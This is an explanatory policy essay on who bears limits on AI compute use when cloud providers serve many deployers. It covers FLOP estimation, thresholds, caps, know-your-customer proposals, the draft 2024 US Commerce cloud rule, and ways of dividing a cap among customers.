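# Who answers for limits on AI computing power when one cloud provider serves many deployers

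## What is a compute-use commitment, and who has to keep it?

A compute-use commitment is a duty that limits how much computing power an organisation may spend on artificial intelligence, or that requires someone to report the amount. Governments write such duties into statutes and export licences, companies can write them into contracts or pledges, and several groups of researchers have proposed them for treaties. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why regulators turn to computing power before data or algorithms. Large AI jobs need physical sites and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can stop a buyer from getting advanced chips. And the arithmetic that chips perform can be counted. Computing power is still only an indirect proxy for risk, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a treaty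 proposal built on such limits, notes.

Most organisations that use AI don't own the chips it runs on. They rent time on the chips, or buy the output of a model that runs on chips someone else has rented. Any duty to limit compute use has to fall on a company somewhere in this chain, and which company should bear it depends first on what can be counted.

### Counting compute

"Compute" is short for computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by a large international group of researchers, uses the word broadly for the hardware, software and infrastructure that AI needs. Rules need a narrower, measurable definition, which is the computing power used to train or run a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication.

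An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers learned from data. Training means repeatedly adjusting those numbers using examples. Inference means running the trained model on a prompt to produce an answer. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Inference is easier to estimate than training. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the total is about 2 × parameters × tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and the formula counts only these "active" ones. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens, a rule of thumb that the European Commission (2025) gives in its guidelines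 on the EU's AI Act. In one of its examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

The guidelines offer a second route, through the hardware. Multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by their peak speed, and by the share of that peak they achieved. Take 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running for 30 days at 40% utilisation:

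1,000 × 2,592,000 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

The largest training runs probably passed a hundred times that figure in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

A company that only runs a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so 200 billion tokens take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, some 4% of the training job above. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) cites an average of about 6,000 tokens per request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. At that average, 200 billion tokens is some 33 million requests, which is a lot for one customer. OpenRouter handles about 2 trillion tokens a day. If all its models had 100 billion active parameters, which is on the high side, its traffic would add up to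 10^25 FLOP in 25 days. The formula leaves out part of the computation a model does to relate tokens to one another. That part is negligible for short texts, but for very long ones the actual total can be much higher.

These methods use different records, held by different companies. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer rented and for how long. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, knows how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it was trained on. The European Commission accepts either method, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

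Even honest totals from the two sides can differ by more than that, because the guidelines count only some chip time. They count compute used to generate private training data, including samples the developer threw away, but not compute used to test the finished model or for exploratory research that only taught the staff something. A bill for chip-hours doesn't separate these uses. The developer is better placed to separate them, though not perfectly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects that leading AI companies track their compute meticulously to manage costs, and identifies sorting it by use as the main difficulty.

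### Thresholds, caps and reports

Commitments on compute take three forms. A threshold is a level at which extra duties begin, though the user may exceed it. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A usage cap is a level that nobody may exceed. A reporting duty requires someone to disclose an amount or an event, and is often attached to a threshold. For example, developers who reach the EU threshold have two weeks to notify the AI Office, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

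Treaty proposals often combine a threshold with a cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Two would require licensing or monitoring from 10^25 FLOP and prohibit training above 10^27. A stricter one would start regulating at 10^22 and prohibit training at 10^24, about as much computation as the 1,000 chips above perform in a month.

Commitments also differ in what they measure. Some count the total FLOP used over a training run or a period, while others measure capacity, which is how much hardware someone can use at once, whatever they do with it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes these as a stock, measured in FLOP, and a flow, measured in FLOP per second. US export law measures capacity as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it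 works on. For an H100, that is 989 × 16, or nearly 16,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. A US rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at 12 million aggregate TPP, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 H100s.

The two measures cover different customers. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, so a customer can stay under that capacity threshold and eventually cross the EU's cumulative one. A customer who rents 10,000 chips for an afternoon would cross the capacity threshold but not the cumulative one. Executive Order 14110, a US order on AI that President Biden signed in 2023 and his successor revoked in January 2025, used both measures. It required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP and on computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation,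 a cluster at the second threshold would take 29 days to reach the first.

The choice of measure can determine whether a limit covers companies that only run models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory approach attach no duty to inference. A company that only runs models is therefore outside all three thresholds, however much it runs. This leaves out a large part of total use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training. A capacity threshold can cover inference because it counts chips regardless of what they are used for.

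Statutes are the most familiar source of these duties, but export licences also impose them. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, total shipments of a licensed chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. That cap limits hardware directly and its use only indirectly. The licence also requires the final recipient to check its own customers, to prevent people excluded by the rules from accessing the chips remotely.

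Contracts can extend a duty beyond what the law directly covers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, suggest that companies that rent out compute could add conditions on AI development to their terms of service and enforce them. Voluntary pledges are less binding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safety frameworks in which a developer promises to take certain measures once its systems reach a stated threshold, which need not be an amount of compute. Treaty limits exist only as proposals.

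Across the EU, the US and the UK, Ansari found no independent technical way to check developers' self-reported compute figures. Anyone who wanted to check them would have to ask another company in the supply chain.

### From chip to user

The chain begins with a chip maker such as Nvidia, which decides what goes into the design and which buyers to supply. It knows how many chips it has sold and to whom, but it sees very little after the sale. The H100 contains counters that track its operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak evidence when a chip's owner wants to cheat.

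The next company in the chain builds the chips into servers and sells them. It has the order, the buyer's name and the delivery address, and it can refuse to ship. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), sellers should also keep records under the November 2026 rule of how the data centre checks its own customers, and treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign to resolve before going ahead.

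The data-centre operator supplies the building, electricity, cooling and guards. Its meters give a rough idea of how hard the machines are working, but power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. It can lock the doors or cut the power, but either step can affect every customer sharing a hall. The operator may not own the chips. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an earlier US export rule, never enforced and now rescinded, that allowed for different parties to own the data centre, guard it, own the computing equipment, handle its digital security and use the compute.

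A cloud provider rents out computing power, whether or not it owns the building or the chips. It is probably the party best placed to observe the hardware in use. Heim and colleagues argue that it could likely use its billing records and basic technical data on how its machines are running to tell a large training run from large-scale inference and estimate the FLOP each consumed. It cannot verify finer details, such as what data went into the training, without access to the customer's code and data. It can limit the customer's computing directly by reducing the number of chips or closing the account.

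Some of a cloud provider's customers are resellers, which rent compute and then rent it out to others. To the cloud provider, a reseller can look like one large customer with a varied workload. The reseller knows who its own customers are and can stop serving any of them. If one of those customers is also a reseller, the cloud provider is another step removed from knowing who uses the compute.

A model host runs a trained model and sells its output, usually by the token, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The host may be the model's developer or another company running a model whose parameters anyone can download. It knows which model is running and how many tokens each account has used, so it can apply the inference formula to each customer. It can also slow an account down or shut it off. Heim and colleagues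 nevertheless exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider, because the customer gets a ready-made model and no control of the hardware. Identity checks are also harder for model hosts. Ansari points out that checks on training customers typically deal with large, identifiable companies running long jobs, whereas API traffic consists of huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software.

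The deployer uses the model in its own product or work. For example, an insurer might add a tool that summarises claims by sending each one to the host's API. The insurer does not rent or configure any chips, and it may not know which country they are in. It receives an invoice for tokens, and to convert those tokens into FLOP it would need the model's number of active parameters, which companies selling access to closed models often keep secret. But the insurer does decide what to use the model for and how often to call it. A deployer that downloads a model and rents chips to run it is its own host.

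The last party is the user, perhaps a claims handler, who sees a document and a summary and may not know which model wrote the summary. Users control only their own requests, but those requests make the chips run.

One company may fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, runs data centres, rents out computing power and trains models. Epoch AI notes that Google's chips serve its own AI laboratory, other internal work and outside cloud customers. Google decides what its laboratory uses computing power for, and can also measure how much it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the cloud providers they rent from. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google.

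*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) found a similar scattering of knowledge when it examined who should answer for an AI system's mistakes. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, users know the reverse, and nobody knows both. The paper is about harm, but the same difficulty applies to compute. The November 2026 rule puts its obligations on companies that supply the hardware and companies that hold it after export, such as data-centre operators (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Suppose an operator leases its machines to a reseller, which rents them to an AI company. The AI company decides how much compute to use, and the reseller has the record of it. The operator has to answer to the US government for use it did not choose and may have no way to measure.

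## Why put duties on cloud providers, and what would they have to do?

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to act as a check on what AI companies report about their compute use, while developers keep the duties they already have. The simplest rule would put every duty on the AI company, because it decides how much compute to use, but the government would then have to rely on the company's own figures. Heim and colleagues warn that these may not always be reliable, since AI companies have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing.

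### The case for an intermediary

Governments already ask private companies to do this kind of work. Airlines verify passengers' identities, keep records of them and refuse to board some. Banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. In some countries, telephone and internet companies must keep data on their customers' activity for a set period.

A regulator would have fewer companies to oversee in cloud computing than in banking, because few can supply enough chips to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,500 H100s to finish in 90 days at 40% utilisation. By working through the companies that can rent out that many chips, a regulator can reach the large AI developers that rent and leave smaller customers alone. The providers' billing records also contain most of the information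 the regulator would need.

Cloud providers can also end a customer's access at any time, or allow a small amount of compute and refuse a large one. By contrast, once a chip has left the country, the exporting government can't recall it or control what the buyer does with it. Egan and Heim (2023) draw this contrast in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* and use it to argue against banning cloud sales to China outright. They think a ban would push Chinese customers towards other suppliers, and the United States would lose both market share and oversight.

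US cloud providers had no obligation to verify who their customers were before renting them advanced AI chips. According to WilmerHale, the Commerce Department had also advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. A company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one.

The argument is weaker where the provider and the AI company are the same firm or close partners, as they often are in frontier AI development. Heim and colleagues say a technology company should not escape the rules by labelling its own use "internal". Even if the rules cover internal use, the company would still be reporting on its own laboratory.

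### Four roles

Heim and colleagues divide the work of a cloud provider into four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider protects buildings, machines and networks so that nobody steals a customer's model. Providers already do much of this because customers expect it. Heim and colleagues think current measures, combined with good practice by the customer, are probably enough against opportunistic attackers but not against well-funded and persistent ones. Of the four roles, this has the least to do with counting compute, but it is still relevant because a thief can run a stolen model on other chips, and the developer's reports would not include that use.

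As a record keeper, a cloud provider stores information about who used which machines and for how long, but doesn't have to analyse it. The records can show a government how compute is distributed across the economy, link an account to a real company, and help investigators after an incident. Heim and colleagues expect much of this information to stay with the provider until an authority has legal grounds to request it, though a regulator might want automatic reports of very large training runs. They rate record keeping as highly feasible because providers already do most of it.

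Verification takes more effort because the provider has to compare its records with what the customer has told it. Suppose a customer has used 10^26 FLOP in total and says it trained several smaller models, none of which reached the threshold. The provider would check whether the pattern of use fits that claim. Its records are probably good enough for that, but not for finer details such as whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. They also want reports in a standard form that someone can add up across providers, because each provider sees only the compute it sells.

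A cloud provider acting as an enforcer restricts access to computing power. It might withhold chips until a developer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run, slow a suspicious job while regulators investigate, or close the account. Closing an account is easy, but a provider cannot currently block one particular model unless it can see the customer's code or data.

That limitation matters when many deployers depend on one cloud customer. If a model host breaks a rule and the provider closes its account, every product built on that host stops working, including those of deployers who did nothing wrong. Heim and colleagues advise keeping verification and enforcement separate, partly because a violation may warrant a milder response than cutting off access. They mention reducing the customer's resources, stopping only the job of concern, or imposing a fine.

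### A threshold with warnings

Egan and Heim make a narrower and more concrete proposal, which borrows the know-your-customer check from banking. The check requires a business to identify its customer and the customer's owners before providing a service. They would apply the full check only to customers who use a great deal of compute.

The US government would first set a threshold for cumulative compute, measured in FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models in 2023. They cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million, so a customer at that level should be able to afford the administrative costs. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if training methods became more efficient or raise it if defences against AI risks improved. Egan and Heim expected training compute to keep doubling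 every six to twelve months, which would bring more developers over any fixed threshold.

The provider would keep a running total of each customer's computation, with warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a customer using 1,000 rented H100s to perform about 10^24 FLOP a month would trigger the warnings after roughly five and eight months and reach the threshold after ten. If the customer had not passed the identity check by then, the provider would cut off its access.

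For the check, the customer would supply proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25% of it. It would also describe in general terms what it wanted the compute for and give details of anyone it sublet the compute to. The provider would compare these answers with official registers and sanctions lists, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding or a request for far more compute than the leading models need.

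Egan and Heim expect warning levels to be particularly effective because they think most customers will either stay far below the threshold or exceed it from the start, so warnings would rarely flag customers of no interest. Providers would usually know about the largest customers in advance, since orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. That pattern is plausible for training, but the running total includes everything the customer does, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training itself. A customer could therefore reach 10^25 FLOP while working on a model that took only a quarter to half of that to train. This does little harm if reaching the threshold leads to an identity check, but it would be a serious error if the threshold were a usage cap.

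Inference raises a similar problem because it also uses chip-hours, though Egan and Heim leave it outside the scope of their paper. A busy model host could cross the threshold without training anything. The cloud provider would learn who owned the host but probably nothing about the deployers that bought its output, since they don't sublet any chips.

US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by breaking their payments into smaller ones, known as structuring. A compute customer could likewise divide its work among accounts or providers. To detect work split among providers, competing companies would have to share information about their customers, which US antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what the law permits, or a statutory exemption.

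The other warning concerns enforcement. Egan and Heim report that regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Under the system that grew from these rules, US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. A compute scheme with a high threshold would involve far fewer customers and should cost much less. It would still need a regulator that could tell when a provider was not doing its checks, and in 2023 the US government had little of the necessary expertise.

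### When does it make sense to use a gatekeeper?

Legal scholars call a private party a "gatekeeper" if it can prevent wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant can by refusing to sign false accounts. In *Gatekeepers*, a 1986 article, the law professor Reinier Kraakman set out four conditions under which holding such a party liable is likely to work. Penalties on the wrongdoer must not be enough by themselves. The gatekeeper must not already have strong enough reasons to intervene. It must be able to prevent the wrongdoing reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for a more obliging gatekeeper. Finally, the law must be able to make the gatekeeper detect the wrongdoing at a reasonable cost.

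How well cloud providers meet the condition about penalties depends on the customer. A large American developer has a known address and plenty of assets, so a regulator can fine it directly. A foreign company that rents chips through a shell company is much harder to punish. This is a reason to focus on customers the government cannot easily reach. Heim and colleagues nevertheless want providers to cover domestic customers at frontier scale. A good reason to include them is that fines do not deter violations that are likely to go unnoticed.

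The case for a legal duty on cloud providers is stronger for reporting than for security. Providers already have strong commercial reasons to invest in security, and some probably run basic checks on large customers because they want to be paid. But they get no commercial benefit from reporting a profitable customer to the government, and some of them own shares in the AI companies they supply.

Reliable prevention is probably the hardest condition to meet. A provider can switch off its own chips, but it can't stop the customer from going to a competitor, moving to another country or buying hardware. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Customers have few alternatives for the very largest jobs, but many more companies can rent out a few hundred chips, so a single provider's refusal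 matters much less for smaller jobs.

Adding up a customer's chip-hours costs a provider little. Identifying the customer's real owners costs more, and finding out what the customer is doing is difficult, partly because providers compete on how little they can see of their customers' work. When a customer buys through a reseller, another company has to do the checks and pass on the results. So cloud providers look like reasonable gatekeepers for very large training runs but poor ones for small or scattered use. The US government's main attempt to make them gatekeepers covered both kinds of use.

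### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, published draft rules titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The rules carried out orders from two presidents. President Trump's order, signed in January 2021, called for US cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers, as a measure against hackers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added reports of large training runs and checks on customers of foreign resellers. According to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, Chinese and Russian hackers rent servers in the United States to obtain a domestic internet address, and the National Security Agency may not monitor American networks.

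The draft rules applied to "infrastructure as a service", which covers computing, storage and networking on which customers can run software they choose. The identity checks had no minimum size, so they covered a free trial or one small virtual server as well as a cluster of thousands of AI chips. The rules probably would not have covered a company that only sold answers from a ready-made model. In that case, the insurer that sends claims to a model host would not have counted as a customer under the rules, but the host would have if it rented its chips.

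Each US provider would have had to write and maintain a customer identification programme. The provider would first establish whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under US law. If they were, the checks would end there. If the customer was foreign, the provider would have to collect a name, an address, payment details, contact details and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would then have to verify the customer's identity, using documents or other evidence, until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. It would also have to set out in the programme what it would do when it couldn't verify someone. Providers would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify to Commerce every year that their programmes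 were up to date.

A US reseller counted as a provider and answered directly to Commerce, though it could agree with its supplier to adopt the supplier's programme. A foreign reseller answered to its US supplier instead.

| Company | Identifying customers | Large training runs by foreign persons |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud provider | Runs its own programme | Reports to Commerce |
| US reseller | Runs its own programme or adopts its supplier's | Reports to Commerce |
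| Foreign reseller | Runs a programme that its US supplier must require | Reports to its US supplier, which informs Commerce |
| Owner of a building that houses another company's machines | Probably no duty | No duty if the company running the machines reports |
| Foreign customer | Supplies the information | No direct duty |

Section 7.303 of the draft required the US supplier to make sure that each foreign reseller ran a proper identification programme, and to give Commerce a copy of the programme within ten days of a request. The supplier had to take steps to close a reseller's account if it received evidence that the reseller had no working programme or was making no honest effort to prevent malicious use. It had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. A separate section required the supplier to certify every reseller's programme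 annually.

This is a flow-down clause that the government would have required. Commerce may have no practical way to inspect a small overseas reseller, but it can punish the American company that supplies the reseller. The approach becomes less certain further down the chain. The definition of a foreign reseller looks broad enough to include a reseller's own reseller, but the US provider has no contract with that second reseller and would have to rely on the first to pass the duty on. Corporate structure also mattered, because an overseas branch of a US provider counted as a US provider, while an overseas subsidiary did not. The subsidiary might still have counted as a foreign reseller if it resold its parent's services.

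Under Section 7.308, a US provider had to file a report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that did or could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Commerce planned to define those models by technical conditions in later rules, possibly including a compute threshold, which Biden's order had set at 10^26 operations. The report would identify the customer, estimate the operations in the training run, give its expected start and end dates, name the type of chip, and describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft. The provider's own records contain some of this information, but much of it, especially the security practices, would have to come from the customer.

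Knowledge included awareness that something was highly probable, and Commerce could infer knowledge if a provider deliberately avoided looking at the facts. Providers also had to describe in their annual certifications the tools they used to detect large training runs.

The draft gave several examples of transactions to report. In one, a US company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. The draft would therefore have covered partnerships in which the cloud provider has a financial interest in its customer. In another example, the parties agree on a smaller model, but changes during training make it likely to meet the conditions, and the provider's duty to report begins then. In a third, a US company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in someone else's building, and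 the company doing the training, not the building's owner, has to report.

The deadlines were awkward when a foreign reseller was involved. The reseller had 15 days from the transaction, or from learning of it, to report to its US supplier. The supplier had to inform Commerce within 30 days of the transaction itself. Under a literal reading, a reseller that discovered a training run after six weeks could still report on time, but its supplier would already have missed the deadline.

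Under Section 7.305, Commerce could inspect any programme, choose which providers to assess based on risk, and request an audit. It asked for comments on whether to make audits compulsory but did not propose to do so. Section 7.309 made it a violation to have no programme, to continue dealing with a foreign reseller that lacked one, or to give Commerce false information, with civil or criminal penalties. Providers with a strong programme against abuse of their services could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

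In Heim and colleagues' terms, the draft would have made providers record keepers and, to some extent, verifiers. Their role as enforcers would have been smaller. They would have had to act against non-compliant resellers, and Commerce could have ordered them to restrict accounts in response to malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues point out that the existing authorities did not require a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. The draft would have required reports on some large training runs, but not those of American customers, and it set no cap on usage.

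### Objections and replies

Commerce had asked for comments on the identity checks in 2021, before training reports were part of the plan, and received 21 comments. Many commenters supported keeping records and generally supported verifying customers. Others thought skilled hackers would get past any identity check. Most expected compliance to be a burden, and some warned that foreign customers would move to companies based elsewhere. Commerce responded by letting each provider design its own checks around its risks. It also left out a requirement to verify national identity numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome, and excluded foreign subsidiaries from the definition of a US provider.

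According to Heim and colleagues, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president, criticised the plan to verify all foreign customers as ineffective against cyber threats, harmful to privacy and bad for the competitiveness of US providers. They don't defend the broad requirement, but argue that a scheme limited to frontier AI would affect only a small number of companies and so avoid much of the burden.

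The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group for companies that provide hosting and other internet services, asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications. This would be much cheaper, particularly for a business that opens many small accounts automatically, and it would make responsibility clearer, since a customer who lied would bear the blame. The draft instead required providers to use reasonable diligence to establish the identity of anyone claiming to be a US person, because a foreign hacker who successfully claimed to be American would escape the remaining checks.

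As a possible compromise, Egan and Heim suggested in 2023 that providers run a light check on all customers and fully investigate only those above the compute threshold. A signed statement might be enough for a customer renting a small server, but it is a weak basis for deciding who may rent 30,000 AI chips.

The effect on small providers is hard to judge from Commerce's figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rules would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, at a total annualised cost of between $270,672 and $171.7 million. That is roughly $11,000 per firm at the low end and $93,000 at the high end. The range is wide mainly because of uncertainty about resellers. The upper estimate includes all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, about 99% of which were small businesses, although the Bureau thought that most of the 1,812 did not resell cloud services.

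The Bureau also estimated that a firm would spend an average of 274 hours learning about the rules and setting up its programme. That is nearly seven weeks of full-time work for one person, a significant burden for a company with ten employees but not for Amazon. The Bureau allowed an average of only 20 minutes for reporting a training run, which seems optimistic given what the report had to contain. It could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because only the providers knew it, and it left the resellers' costs out of the total.

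Commerce considered exempting small companies but decided against it because attackers could use an unregulated small provider to harm the wider network. This reasoning makes sense for hacking, since an attacker may need only one server, but it is a poor argument for compute-related duties. A small host with a few dozen chips can't supply a frontier training run, so a compute threshold could exempt it with little loss. The draft put both policies into one set of rules, although the hacking policy needs to cover far more companies, and much of industry's opposition concerned that policy.

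### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, as Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In* (2025) reports. This removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the foreign-reseller programmes. The identity checks for providers' own customers were based on a separate order that Trump issued in 2021.

Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the draft. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. Cloud providers therefore have no duty to follow it. Some customer checks have since come through export law instead. The November 2026 rule requires hardware suppliers to ask whether certain foreign data centres serve restricted customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes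 License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

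## How can a cap or threshold be divided among many customers?

A cloud provider can stay within a limit on its total compute while one of its customers uses far more than the rest. Suppose a provider may supply at most 10^25 FLOP per quarter, and each of its 200 deployers uses 4 × 10^22. Together they use 8 × 10^24, which leaves a fifth of the cap free. An equal share of the cap would be 5 × 10^22. One deployer then increases its use to 2 × 10^24, or 40 equal shares. The provider's total rises to 9.96 × 10^24, which is still within the cap. If that deployer's use reaches 2.5 × 10^24, the total rises to 10.46 × 10^24 and exceeds the cap.

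At 40% utilisation, an ordinary deployer in this example runs about 13 H100s all quarter. The growing deployer runs 650 and then about 810. The whole cap is equivalent to about 3,250, so the provider is fairly small. For comparison, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives figures for ChatGPT's traffic which imply that OpenAI's users generate about 2 × 10^24 FLOP of inference every day.

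A government could divide such a limit in several ways, and they treat the growing deployer very differently.

| Design | Who holds the duty | Who measures | What the regulator sees | When the deployer wants 2.5 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each customer | Provider must report; customer takes on any duties above the threshold | Provider | Customers above the threshold | Provider reports it, but nobody has to stop |
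| One cap on the provider | Provider | Provider | One total | Provider chooses whom to cut |
| Cap on each deployer, by contract | Deployer answers to its supplier, and the provider to the regulator | Provider or model host | Mostly the provider's assurance that the contracts are in place | Deployer has to stop much earlier, at its own limit |
| Tradable allowances | Whoever must hold the allowances | Provider or model host | Each holder's allowances and use | Deployer buys allowances, and the price decides who cuts back |

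### A threshold for each customer

If the government sets a reporting threshold of 10^24 FLOP per customer per quarter, a provider could count each customer's use with the method described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The provider gathers its bills, its logs of which chips it assigned to whom, and any readings of utilisation or power. It uses these to work out the FLOP for each job. If it has no direct measurement of utilisation, it assumes a standard figure or infers one from power use. It then adds up each customer's jobs, checks the result against the chip-hours it billed, and reports the totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or an accredited auditor.

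The 199 ordinary deployers would never come near the threshold. The growing deployer, using compute at a steady rate towards 2 × 10^24, would cross it after about 45 days, but with reports only twice a year, the regulator might not find out for several months. That delay is acceptable for an audit but much too long for stopping a training run. Egan and Heim's proposed running totals and early warnings would be more useful for that.

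A deployer that crosses the threshold isn't cut off. The threshold also doesn't limit total use. All 200 deployers could use 9 × 10^23 each without triggering a report, and their combined use would be 18 times the provider's cap in the example. A regulator that cares about the total needs a separate limit.

A provider also has a reason not to report a good customer. Avellar and Grunewald see this weakness in a related proposal to audit customer checks, and suggest that BIS compare the reports it receives with shipment records. For compute, an auditor could compare the sum of all customers' totals with the number of chips the provider has. Avellar and Grunewald rate compute audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive and, like Egan and Heim, would want providers to share information about their customers. The United States has no system yet for accrediting such auditors.

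This design burdens new entrants the least, because they have no obligations until they are large. Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have little effect on competition because it would cover only customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. A threshold of 10^24 would cover much smaller customers. About 325 H100s running for a quarter would reach it, and even buying them would cost only about $10 million at the $30,000 per chip that Bornstein and Bedi give. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the government could tie a similar threshold to a known quantity, such as the amount of compute produced annually, to keep it from covering too many companies over time.

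### One cap on the provider

With a single cap, the provider reports one number and the regulator leaves the rest to the provider. This design is the easiest to supervise, but it gives the regulator the least information, since a total of 9.96 × 10^24 could come from 249 ordinary deployers or from 199 and one very large one.

At that total, the provider has room for only one more ordinary deployer. The applicant after that has to wait, even though it wants a fiftieth of the computing power the growing deployer uses. New entrants therefore lose out well before anyone breaks the cap, and the regulator may never hear about them.

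When the growing deployer asks for 2.5 × 10^24, the provider has to cut 4.6 × 10^23 from the total. It could cut everyone by 4.4%, hold the growing deployer to 2.04 × 10^24 (about 18% less than it wants), or close 12 of the small accounts. Closing the small accounts may be commercially attractive, because the large customer buys as much as 62 small ones and is probably easier to serve. The provider could also raise prices until demand falls, and keep the extra money.

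A provider that trains its own models has a conflict of interest, because it could keep the computing power allowed under the cap for itself and turn customers away. The same conflict arises if it owns shares in a customer. A regulator could require it to publish a rationing rule in advance, such as equal percentage cuts or priority for existing reservations. Equal cuts are the easiest to audit, but a deployer that expects them might book more than it needs. Priority for reservations protects customers with long contracts, which new companies tend not to have.

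Timing also matters because a quarterly total builds up day by day. If the large deployer does most of its work in the first two months, customers who need chips in the third face a shortage. The provider can avoid this by limiting how many chips each customer may use at once, but it is then dividing capacity instead of the FLOP total in the law.

A cap per provider also does not limit total use. If every provider may supply 10^25, each new provider raises the possible total by another 10^25. Regulators could cap the combined total, but they would then have to divide it among providers, which is the same problem as dividing a cap among customers.

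### A limit in each deployer's contract

Flow-down clauses divide the cap among customers in advance, so the choice isn't left to the provider during a shortage. The regulator caps the provider at 10^25, as before. The provider then writes a limit of 5 × 10^22 into each of its 200 contracts, reserves the right to measure use, and states what happens when a customer reaches the limit. If it rents to a model host, the host has to put matching limits into its contracts with deployers. The provider remains answerable to the regulator, and the deployer answers only to its supplier unless the law also makes the deployer directly responsible.

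The growing deployer would now breach its contract as soon as it passed 5 × 10^22, and its use of 2 × 10^24 would be a serious breach even though the provider was within its cap. If the provider enforces the clause, the total stops at 8.01 × 10^24, and about a fifth of the permitted compute goes unused because the other deployers don't need their full shares. This is wasteful, but it prevents the concentration that the provider-wide cap allows.

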